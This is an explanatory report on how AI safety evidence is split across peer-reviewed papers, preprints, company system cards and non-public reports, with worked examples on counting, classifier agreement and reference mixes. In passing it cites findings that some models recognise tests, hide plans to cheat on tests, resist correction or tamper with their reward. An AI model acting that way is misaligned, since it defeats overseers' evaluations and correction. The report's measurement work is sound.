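# Where AI safety evidence is published: papers, system cards and non-public reports

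## What counts as safety evidence and where it can appear

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the companies that build the systems all work on it. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers.

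University groups usually publish their safety findings in papers. A company that releases a new model usually publishes a long document of test results with it, which no journal reviews. Other results stay inside the company or go confidentially to a government or an outside tester. Someone who reads only journals and conference proceedings may therefore see most of what people know about the safety of current models, or rather little of it. To find out which, one would need to know how much of the evidence is in papers, how much is in company documents and how much is not public. This is hard, in large part because one must first decide what counts as evidence and how to measure the amount of it.

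### Safety evidence and safety research

Safety evidence is a result or record that bears on whether an AI system can cause harm or whether its safeguards work. Safety research is broader and includes developing methods, such as a way to train models to refuse requests for help with weapons. If the group that invents such a method then tests a named model and finds that it still answers 4% of these requests (an invented figure), that result is evidence about the model. Many papers contain both methods and evidence. Evidence can also come from outside research. For example, a server log of an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as running programs) breaking into a company's network is evidence because it records harm, regardless of who kept the log or why.

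A count of safety papers therefore measures research, and it overstates the amount of safety evidence. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of conference papers, found that most of the safety papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) or alignment training (teaching a model to behave as its developers intend), and that fewer than 1% draw on deployed systems. The rest can still contain evidence, such as a successful attack on a named model or a test before release.

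The relevance of a result also depends on which model was tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They estimate that about half of the abstracts frame their conclusions around "AI" as a category, and the median paper tested a model well behind the best one publicly available at the time. The audit covers research on what models can do rather than whether they are safe, but safety papers can make the same mistake. A failure in an old, cheap model is evidence about that model, but only weak evidence about its successors.

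Evidence also differs from argument. In some industries, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the parts of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, "This model cannot help a novice make a weapon" is a claim, test scores are evidence, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. A long document may contain a lot of argument and very few results.

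### Where the evidence appears

The table covers seven kinds of document. It describes usual practice, and there are exceptions to most of its cells.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it first | How fast it appears | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Researchers, in universities or companies | Independent reviewers | Months, sometimes over a year | Rare; formal corrections or retraction |
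| Preprint | The same researchers | Nobody, beyond a brief screening | Days | New versions; the old ones stay public |
| Forum post | Anyone with an account | Usually nobody | Hours | The author can edit it |
| System card | The developer | The developer's staff | Usually with the model | The developer can revise or replace it |
| Risk report | The developer | The developer's staff, sometimes an outside reviewer | No common schedule | New editions |
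| Evaluator's report | An outside tester | The tester, often with the developer's comments | Depends on the terms of access | The tester can revise it |
| Non-public report | Company staff or an outside tester | Whoever receives it | Never, unless someone releases it | Outsiders cannot tell |

A peer-reviewed paper is one that a journal or conference accepted after independent researchers reviewed it. Reviewers can demand changes, though they seldom repeat the experiments. The process is slow by industry standards. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) searched for sources for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* between July and October 2025, and the paper came out in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. Frontier developers release new models every few weeks or months, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, so a peer-reviewed result often concerns a model that its developer has since replaced.

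A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the repository arXiv, before peer review or without it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, describes such repositories as often the first outlet for research in the field. Preprints can change after they are posted, so two people who cite the same title may have read different texts. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) had reached its sixth version a year after it first appeared. *Frontier Lag* was posted in May 2026, and its September version discusses a rival preprint from 10 September. A preprint can also become a peer-reviewed paper, as *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* did, so two counts of the same literature a year apart can classify the same work differently.

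Forum posts appear mostly on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where readers check them in the comments after publication. A typical example is the LessWrong post *On closed-door AI safety research*. It states confidently, "based on multiple accounts", that frontier developers keep some safety research internal, but is much more tentative about why. One reply suggests that companies prefer not to share work on supervising very capable models because it also helps make models more capable. The post is evidence that some safety research goes unpublished, but it doesn't estimate how much, and it relies mainly on accounts that outsiders cannot inspect.

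Grey literature is the common name for public documents published outside journals and conferences. It includes forum posts, company reports and institute reports, and its boundary with preprints can depend on where a document is posted. Gringras and Salahshoor define it as work that has not been peer reviewed and is not on arXiv or two similar repositories. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card both on its own website and as the last part of the technical report on arXiv, so under that definition the website copy is grey literature and the arXiv copy is a preprint.

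A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Most of its content is first-party evaluation, which is testing by the company that made the model. Third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents in the AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents, have their own system cards.

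A risk report is closer to a safety case. In it, the developer argues for a particular assessment of how much risk its models pose, often removing parts of the report before publication. The report can reuse results from a system card, so it is easy to count the same results twice.

Evaluators' reports come from outside testers such as AISI or the non-profit METR. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several activities that people often confuse. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Assessment means either or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment that gives others assurance about a company's claims or its compliance with standards. According to the paper, testers who need non-public information usually get access through individual contracts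 whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors do this kind of testing at METR and Apollo Research, so they know how the contracts work but also have an interest in better access. If they are right, the evaluators' reports that reach the public may not be a representative sample of those that exist.

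A non-public report stays inside a company or goes only to an evaluator or a government. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how their models might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because publishing them could help an attacker. They also expect that companies may use some dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders cannot test them. They propose publishing a summary or redacted version of a report and giving the full text to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* claims that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour non-public disclosure. This does not necessarily mean that less is public than before, since a report that now goes to a regulator might previously have gone to nobody.

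Literature reviews give some of these documents more weight than others. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, puts peer-reviewed conference and journal papers in its strongest tier of evidence and blogs and technical notes in its fourth. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of work on AI agents, treats findings that several peer-reviewed papers agree on as established, publications from company laboratories as intermediate, and a claim from a single preprint as provisional. These rules are sensible for judging a method, but they help less with a question about a model released last month, because there will probably be no peer-reviewed papers on it yet.

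### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of model cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed releasing each model with a one- or two-page record. Researchers had found bias in commercial face recognition only after the products were in use, so the card would include test results broken down by group, such as sex and skin type. It had nine parts, from intended use to caveats. In 2022 Meta argued that a product rarely consists of one model. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed system cards, which describe a whole system's components and how they interact. Meta's first system card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a feed. Meta conceded in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that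 such a card goes out of date as the system changes, and that too much detail could help an attacker.

OpenAI then used the name for a different kind of document. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) describes a new model's safety problems, including convincing falsehoods and illicit advice, and what the company did about them before release. A footnote in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, cites both earlier kinds of card as inspiration. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is a web page with a date at the top. Cards can still go out of date, as Meta had warned, and *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) calls for "living" cards that record each update and each repaired fault, like a software changelog.

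### The share as a fraction

Let P be the number of results in papers, G the number in other public documents, and N the number that nobody has published. The papers' share of the evidence is

P / (P + G + N)

Preprints can go under P or G, and each study has to specify which. Whether to count documents or the separate results inside them is a bigger choice. Suppose there are 40 papers with one result each and 2 system cards with 30 results each. Papers then make up 40 of the 42 published documents, but only 40 of the 100 published results. Suppose companies also hold 100 unpublished results.

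| Unit of count | In papers | In system cards | Unpublished | Papers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, public only | 40 | 2 | left out | 95% |
| Results, public only | 40 | 60 | left out | 40% |
| Results, public and unpublished | 40 | 60 | 100 | 20% |

The papers are the same in every row. A headline could correctly put their share of the evidence in this imaginary field at either 95% or 20%.

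The last row is a problem in practice because nobody outside the companies knows N. Since N cannot be negative, a papers' share calculated without it is an upper limit on the true share. How far the true share falls below that limit depends again on the unit counted. If the 100 unpublished results are in two internal reports, the papers' share of documents falls only from 95% to 91%, but their share of results halves.

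Counting results is also difficult, because one test can count as one result or several. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces each reported score through five levels, from a family of related tests down to a single scoring rule, and notes that safety test suites report results by category of risk. Suppose each invented system card describes 5 tests, each scored in 6 risk categories. Counting scores gives 30 results per card, while counting tests gives 5 and raises the papers' share of the public evidence from 40% to 80%. Six scores from one test are also not six independent findings. When an outside tester's finding appears in both the tester's own report and the developer's system card, someone has to decide whether to count it once or twice.

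Five searches of arXiv and the web in October 2026 found no study that measures the whole fraction, with papers, system cards and non-public reports counted together. The searches could have missed one, but a study with real figures for N would need the companies' cooperation and would probably be well known. *Evaluation Cards* comes nearest to a count by result. Its database holds about 102,000 results on 5,816 models. Most are scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), many of which have nothing to do with safety. The database separates results by whether the developer or someone else reported them, not by kind of document, and it contains nothing non-public.

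### Recall and precision

Even P, the easiest of the three numbers, is an estimate, because nobody reads every paper. Researchers search a database by keyword or have a program classify the papers, and both methods miss some relevant papers and include some irrelevant ones. Recall is the fraction of all relevant papers that a search finds. Precision is the fraction of the papers it finds that are relevant. Suppose 100 relevant papers exist and a search returns 80 papers, of which 60 are relevant. Recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%, and precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%. A researcher who knows neither figure will report 80 relevant papers. One who knows both can correct the count by multiplying 80 by 0.75 and dividing by 0.6, which gives 100.

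For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a large open index of scholarly work, for terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". Such a search misses a paper that tests GPT-4 but mentions only a "conversational assistant" in its title and abstract. To estimate how many papers they had missed, they drew a random sample of 9,379 from the 132,899 records in two relevant topics, dated 2023 onwards, that their search had not caught. Of these, 336 (3.58%) met their criteria. Scaled up to the whole pool, that makes about 4,761 missed papers against the 7,138 they had found, which suggests that the search found roughly 60% of the qualifying papers. A language model decided which papers qualified, so any errors it made affect the estimate.

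They could estimate recall only because the missing papers were in OpenAlex, where a random sample could include them. No index lists the test results that developers keep private, so outsiders have nothing to sample from and cannot estimate recall for that part of the evidence.

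## Two counts of AI safety papers at the main conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which review and reject papers much as journals do. Three of the most important are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Their proceedings are public, so they are the easiest place to start measuring how much of the evidence appears in papers, though researchers usually count whole papers rather than the individual results in them.

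Two counts from 2026 each used a language model to read the title and abstract of every accepted paper. Their totals for safety papers are close, but they differ by a factor of more than three on how many of those papers concern the dangers that companies test for before a release.

### The totals

One count comes from a public tracker of papers at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted each of the 55,794 papers into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety.

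The other count is in *Whose Safety?*, which covers the same three conferences from 2020 to 2025 and seven others: AAAI (a general AI conference), three on language processing and three on ethics. Of 69,290 papers, it counts 2,182 (3.1%) as safety papers. The paper argues more broadly that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people, and it reports that none of the 2,182 abstracts names a Black community.

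| Year | Three conferences (tracker) | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2021–22 | 79 (0.8%) | 126 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | not covered |

The averages over all years hide most of the growth. Three quarters of the tracker's safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

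The yearly shares in the two counts match closely, but the counts are not very independent, so the match may be only weak evidence that either is accurate.

At the three conferences they share, the two counts cover the same number of papers in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and nearly the same number over all six years (41,114 and 40,885). Both used DeepSeek models to sort papers into almost the same four classes, and all 17 of the tracker's safety topics reappear among the 19 in *Whose Safety?* If DeepSeek's models tend to misread a certain kind of abstract, both counts contain the error.

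### How reliable the labels are

*Whose Safety?* sorted its papers in two stages. In the first, a model assigned every paper to one of the four classes. The model was told to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because the second stage could remove wrongly kept papers but not recover dropped ones. This left 3,172 candidates for safety and 5,202 for ethics. In the second stage, a model with a longer prompt scored how central the concern was to each paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to others, and 3 for the main goal. Dropping the papers that scored 1 removed 990 of the safety candidates, nearly a third, so the final count depends heavily on this score.

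To check the labels, the study gave samples of the papers to a model from a different family, Gemma 4. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage. On whether it should survive the second stage they agreed 85% of the time, which sounds high. But if both models say yes to most papers, they will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

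κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each model assigned labels at random in the proportions it actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the second stage it was only 0.46, which is moderate by the usual convention.

The published figures also imply that nearly all the disagreements were papers that Gemma would have kept and DeepSeek dropped. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.46, chance agreement must have been about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) is about 0.46. The DeepSeek model passed 77% of the candidates, so chance agreement reaches 72% only if Gemma passed about 91%. Using Gemma's decisions instead would have made the total for ethics and safety together nearly a fifth higher.

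There is some reason to prefer the lower count. One of the study's authors read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed at this stage, and sided with DeepSeek on 29. *Whose Safety?* also reports a value of 0.79 for a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which does not fall when one label dominates. Still, the author used the same abstracts and definitions as the models, and read only papers on which the models disagreed, so any mistake that both models made would have gone unnoticed. The study therefore did not measure precision or recall for its safety papers. Both models also ran at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, so a repeat could classify some borderline papers differently.

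The tracker offers a different kind of check by publishing the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can dispute a label, but its summary of results gives no error rate. According to the tracker, the border between safety and neighbouring subjects such as hallucination, explainability and fairness is fuzzy.

### The same percentage, different papers

Definitions matter more than these errors, as an earlier classification shows. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model decide which of these were really about safety or ethics. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched both kinds. That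 makes 2.8% of all the papers, or 3.4% with the mixed ones, on either side of the 3.1% in *Whose Safety?*

But the two counts largely cover different papers. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, the first stage of *Whose Safety?* classified only 27.3% as safety, while it put 31.0% in reliability and 32.1% in general machine learning. The two studies' labels matched for 81.1% of the ethics papers.

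This is because Roytburg and Miller use an older and broader meaning of safety, which includes making any model robust to unusual inputs or honest about its uncertainty. *Whose Safety?* deliberately uses the narrower meaning in frontier developers' safety policies, which covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Under the narrower meaning, a paper on an image classifier that fails in fog is about reliability rather than safety. Broader categories give higher counts; for example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 1,278 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2024, more than twice the 580 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* finds for that year.

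### The topics closest to company testing

According to *Whose Safety?*, developers' safety policies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Four topics in the two counts come closest to that list. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with an attack, for example. Research on scheming and deception is about whether a model hides its aims, and control research is about ways to prevent harm even if it does. Biorisk covers biological weapons and accidents.

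| Main topic of the paper | Three conferences (tracker) | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| All four | 101 (4.3%) | 28 (1.3%) |

*Whose Safety?* counts 28 papers at ten conferences, while the tracker counts 101 at three. The choice of conferences cannot explain this gap, because including seven more could lower the percentage but not the number of papers.

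The two counts cover different years, which could explain part of the difference between them. If they agreed on every paper from 2020 to 2025, at most 28 of the tracker's 101 papers would come from those years. There were only nine safety papers of any kind in 2019, so at least 64 would have to come from 2026. The four topics would then have grown from at most 2.1% of the tracker's safety papers in 2020–2025 to at least 6.4% in 2026. That is possible, since the tracker describes evaluations of dangerous capabilities and work on scheming as growing from almost nothing, but it would be a very steep rise. The tracker's labels are public, so anyone could settle this by sorting the 101 papers by year.

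Different definitions probably explain the rest. *Whose Safety?* has two topics that the tracker lacks, harm and trustworthiness evaluations (91 papers) and auditing and third-party evaluation (13 papers). A model using the tracker's list has to put these papers under other topics, and dangerous-capability evaluations is an obvious choice for some of them. Adding all 104 to the 28 would give 132 papers, or 6.0%, which is more than the tracker's share. Not all of them belong there, because the harm topic also covers biased and unfair outputs, but moving about two thirds of them would close the gap.

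Something similar seems to have happened with attacks on models. The tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, while *Whose Safety?* has 127 and 422. Together the two topics make up about 25% of safety papers in both counts. The models used for the counts apparently found a similar amount of this work but divided it differently between the two topics.

The agreement checks do not measure how reliably the models separated the four topics in the table and the two extra ones, because all six fall in the same broad group. Gemma and DeepSeek agreed on 85% of papers, with a kappa of 0.83, when they sorted papers into these groups, but confusing one of the six topics with another would not lower either figure.

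Whether the right figure is 1% or 4%, it is small. *Whose Safety?* concludes that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output. This goes too far, I think the numbers show,

 because another 113 papers are about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, which is also a worry about losing control. Some of the 422 red-teaming papers presumably try to extract dangerous information as well.

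A conference count can also be low even when people are doing the work, because it leaves out preprints. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, is the kind of study in question, but *Whose Safety?* cites it as a preprint and so does not count it.

### What "deployed systems" means

*Whose Safety?* reports that 0.8% of 2,182 safety papers (about 17) draw on deployed systems and 0.4% (about 9) audit a system. Among ethics papers, the shares are 4.8% and 4.9%. It may be hasty to conclude from these figures that academic safety researchers almost never test the products people use.

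The appendix suggests a narrower meaning of "deployed case". For each paper, the model recorded one or more types of evidence from a list that includes automated metrics, participant studies and "deployed case". It separately recorded one or more methods, including system evaluation, attack and audit. If a paper tested a commercial chatbot by sending it harmful requests through its API and scoring the replies with software, the natural method label would be "system evaluation" or "attack", and the natural evidence label would be "automated metrics". The model could also add "deployed case", since it could choose several labels, but nothing in the published list particularly suggests that it should.

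So such a paper would probably not count towards the 0.8%. The full prompt, about 4,100 words long, may define the term differently, but it is due for release only when a venue accepts the paper. If the reading above is right, the 0.8% is the share of papers that follow a system in actual use, such as a study of a hospital's algorithm and the patients it failed to refer, and is little guide to how many papers test commercial models. That number could be much larger, because 21.4% of the safety papers design attacks and 93.8% use automated metrics.

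These percentages may be unreliable for two further reasons. The reported agreement checks cover several labels, but not the type of evidence or the method. The model also had only the abstracts, so it would miss that a paper tests a named product if the abstract mentions only "state-of-the-art models". Auditing is the main topic of 13 papers but the method of only about 9, perhaps because some of the 13 discuss how audits should work without carrying one out.

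Testing a commercial model through its interface produces safety evidence, whether or not anyone calls the model deployed. Neither count shows how many papers include such a test.

### A much larger database

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, looked for AI safety articles far beyond the main conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 came out between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The estimate covers only articles with an English title or abstract. They come from a database that, according to ETO's *Documentation*, holds over 280 million scholarly works, including journal articles, working papers and preprints.

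ETO's 2% appears lower than the tracker's 4.2%, even though ETO's definition of AI safety is clearly broader on balance. It includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, much of which *Whose Safety?* puts under reliability or ethics. However, it leaves out most work on privacy and makes policy research less likely to count.

ETO's share differs from the two conference counts mostly because its data stop in 2023, just before the steep rise at the conferences. Up to the end of 2023, safety made up 0.9% of papers in both the tracker and *Whose Safety?* ETO's 2% for similar years is about twice as high, as one would expect from its broader definition. The comparison is still rough, because ETO divides by all AI research, including applied work that would never go to NeurIPS. The 2% is also out of date, since ETO's public dashboard now covers 2019 to 2024, according to its *Announcing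 Updates to the Research Almanac*.

ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand. On articles held back for testing, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Correcting for both lowers the count from 45,000 to about 41,000. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total, but more than a quarter of the articles on the list may not belong there.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain. Staff picked the articles for labelling partly from safety conferences and workshops. Safety articles are rarer in the whole database, which leaves more irrelevant articles that could be included by mistake, so precision may be lower. People also disagreed about the labels. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label only 75% of the time. Better software would not remove this disagreement about what AI safety is. ETO therefore describes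 its numbers as estimates.

### What the conference counts leave out

The tracker and *Whose Safety?* cover only papers that a main conference accepted. The tracker gives acceptance rates of 20% to 30%. If safety papers are accepted at the same rates, conferences reject between two and four safety submissions for every one they accept. Many of the rejected submissions are earlier versions of papers that another conference later accepted, so the number of papers that were never accepted is smaller, but nobody has counted them.

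Journals and workshops are missing too, as are two kinds of publication that a reader might expect to be included. One is Findings, a series for papers that the language-processing conferences judged sound but did not accept for the main programme. The other is the separate NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, where one would expect many new safety tests. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study by Ren, Basart and colleagues of whether safety benchmarks measure safety, appeared in that track, according to the bibliography of Roytburg and Miller. *Whose Safety?* cites it but does not count it.

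Preprints are the largest category of public work left out. Roytburg and Miller sensibly exclude them because they lack peer review and could cause the same work to be counted twice. Leaving them out does little harm to a study of academic collaboration, but it does more harm to a measure of what people know about current models, because the newest results are usually in preprints. People have begun to build wider collections. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of such papers and reports that work to add forum and blog posts was under way.

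The tracker's conference counts include 107 safety papers with an author from Google DeepMind, 74 with one from OpenAI and 51 with one from Anthropic. But most of the growth comes from elsewhere. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the tracker follows, compared with 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. Researchers outside these organisations can usually test only publicly available models.

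System cards, which companies publish with their models, are not conference papers, so neither count includes them. Unpublished work is missing from all of these sources, including ETO's 280 million records. ETO's *Documentation* for its public dashboard notes that companies and militaries may never write up some of their research, and that ETO cannot tell how much of this research exists.

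## Two evidence reviews: one limited to peer review, one open to company sources

A literature review starts from a question, so it can include any relevant source, including the journals, preprints and company documents that conference counts leave out. But how much of the evidence it covers depends largely on which kinds of document its authors decide to include.

Two large reviews of AI safety use different kinds of sources. *AI Safety for Everyone*, by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, draws mainly on peer-reviewed papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also cites system cards, company blog posts and preprints. Kasirzadeh helped write both, so the difference probably reflects their purposes more than a dispute over what counts as good evidence. The first review maps what safety researchers work on, while the second informs governments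 about the newest AI systems, on which there are few peer-reviewed papers.

### 383 papers, mostly from two databases

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes that cover mostly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to match three groups of terms in its title, abstract or keywords. The first group named the technology, such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The second contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The third covered stages of a system's life, from "design" and "model" to "deploy" and "delete". They finished searching on 1 November 2023.

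They also used snowballing, which means following citations from known papers to related ones. This can find papers that use unusual terms or are missing from the databases. They started from 11 influential papers, several of which they cite as arXiv preprints.

After duplicates were removed, the review had 2,666 papers from databases and 117 from snowballing. Screening by title and abstract, and then by full text, excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about 14% of the total. At least 266 of these must have come from the databases, so the review may include some preprints but mostly covers peer-reviewed work.

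The most common risk in the 383 papers is noise and outliers, where a model fails because its data contain errors or unusual cases. The least common is undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that resists correction or tampers with its own reward. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety and that people should not equate it with preventing human extinction. Their search terms favour this conclusion, though it may well be right. "Robust" is the standard word for a classifier that tolerates noisy data, so searching for it finds many papers about noisy data. None of the search terms is as closely tied to deception or dangerous capabilities.

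The search also returned surprisingly few papers, only 2,666. The Emerging Technology Observatory estimated about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, also including robustness. Even if the two databases held only a small part of these, one would expect a search for such common words to return far more. *AI Safety for Everyone* does not explain the difference. Its 383 papers are therefore better treated as a sample of the peer-reviewed field than as a count of it.

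Most of the sample is also research rather than evidence about particular systems. The largest category by method is papers that develop and test algorithms, such as classifiers that resist attack.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their focus on peer review "inherently excludes a significant portion of the AI safety landscape", including preprints, discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and the continuing output of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They do not estimate how large the excluded portion is.

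### A reference list with asterisks

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts. The report covers evidence published before December 2025. It describes who wrote and reviewed the text but not how the writers searched for sources, so an outsider cannot repeat the search or estimate how much relevant evidence it missed.

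The list has 1,451 references, according to BISI's short summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on "industry-affiliated" references, which are those published by a for-profit AI company or those with more than half of their authors affiliated with such a company.

The table shows a hand count of the first 300 references, about a fifth of the list. Bengio and colleagues did not produce these figures. The second and third columns split the references without an asterisk by whether the entry names a journal or conference.

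| References | With an asterisk | Without: journal or conference | Without: anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 45 | 23 | 32 |
| 101–200 | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| 201–300 | 18 | 33 | 49 |
| Total | 93 (31%) | 88 (29%) | 119 (40%) |

The last column contains preprints by academics, reports from institutes such as METR and Epoch AI, government documents and news articles. A few entries, such as law reviews and a workshop paper, could go in either of the last two columns. The first column is less doubtful because it is based on the printed asterisks.

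The share of references with an asterisk falls steeply after the first hundred, partly because the first 39 mostly belong to a table of example AI systems, where a company's own document is the obvious source. Of those 39, 31 have an asterisk. Excluding all 39 lowers the share among the first 300 references from 31% to 24% (62 of 261). Neither figure is an estimate for safety evidence, because many of the 300 are about how developers build AI, what it can do and how fast it may improve. The later chapters on weapons, loss of control and safeguards could have a very different mix.

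None of the 93 entries with an asterisk names a journal or conference. Of these, 56 link to arXiv and 37 to other websites, mostly company sites. Only nine are system cards or model cards.

The printed rule does not explain this pattern. Under that rule, a journal article should also get an asterisk if most of its authors work for an AI company. But the conference paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. A well-known conference paper by OpenAI researchers about training models to follow instructions also has none. The clearest case is the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company. The paper appears twice in the list, with an asterisk on the company's version (reference 167) but not on the version in *Nature* (reference 270).

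In practice, Bengio and colleagues seem to use the asterisk only for industry work published outside journals and conferences. If so, more of the 300 references come from industry than the 93 that are marked. Finding the industry share would require checking who wrote the other 207.

### What would remain under a peer-review rule

If Bengio and colleagues had accepted only journal and conference papers, they would have kept about 88 of the first 300 entries. They could have included some of the others by citing later, peer-reviewed versions, but many of the company documents have no such version.

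A peer-review rule would affect the systems in the table of examples unevenly. The table lists 12 language systems with one source each, and the rule would remove all 12 sources. Eleven come from the developers, including Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reference 2) and OpenAI's for GPT-5 (reference 7). The twelfth is a preprint about a model called Apertus. The table also lists four systems that predict the structure of molecules, and two of those have papers in *Nature* or *Nature Communications*.

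The rule would also weaken the evidence on situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which affects how far people can trust other safety results. The report's update on loss of control cites three sources as evidence that some models can distinguish tests from real use. One is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (reference 33). The other two have no asterisk (references 726 and 741). The report cites only one source, with an asterisk, as evidence that some models learn to hide their plans to cheat on tests (reference 430).

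A peer-review rule would exclude the system card and, if the pattern in the first 300 references continues, reference 430. The remaining two might also be excluded, because the lack of an asterisk does not mean a paper passed peer review. In the first 300 references, only 88 of the 207 without an asterisk name a journal or conference. The finding about recognising tests would therefore have at most two sources, and the finding about hidden plans would probably have none.

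Some claims can hardly come from anyone but the companies, because independent researchers usually do not have the internal test results or user records behind them. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also rely on companies' security analyses for evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks. If a review excluded these sources, its readers would learn about the findings much later, if at all.

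Companies have an interest in how their models look, so it is reasonable to warn readers about the source. The asterisk does this without discarding the evidence. But the warning is crude, because the same asterisk marks a product announcement, a system card and a preprint with a full description of its methods.

### The mix in reviews of safety cases

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a review of work on safety cases, reports the mix of its sources. It collected papers until August 2025 and ended up with 112 studies.

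| Type of publication | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 40 | 35.7% |
| arXiv preprints | 35 | 31.3% |
| Conference papers | 31 | 27.7% |
| Other | 6 | 5.4% |

A strict peer-review rule would have excluded nearly a third of this review's material. It would probably have removed newer work in particular, because the number of studies rises sharply from 2024 and the review describes its arXiv papers as recent.

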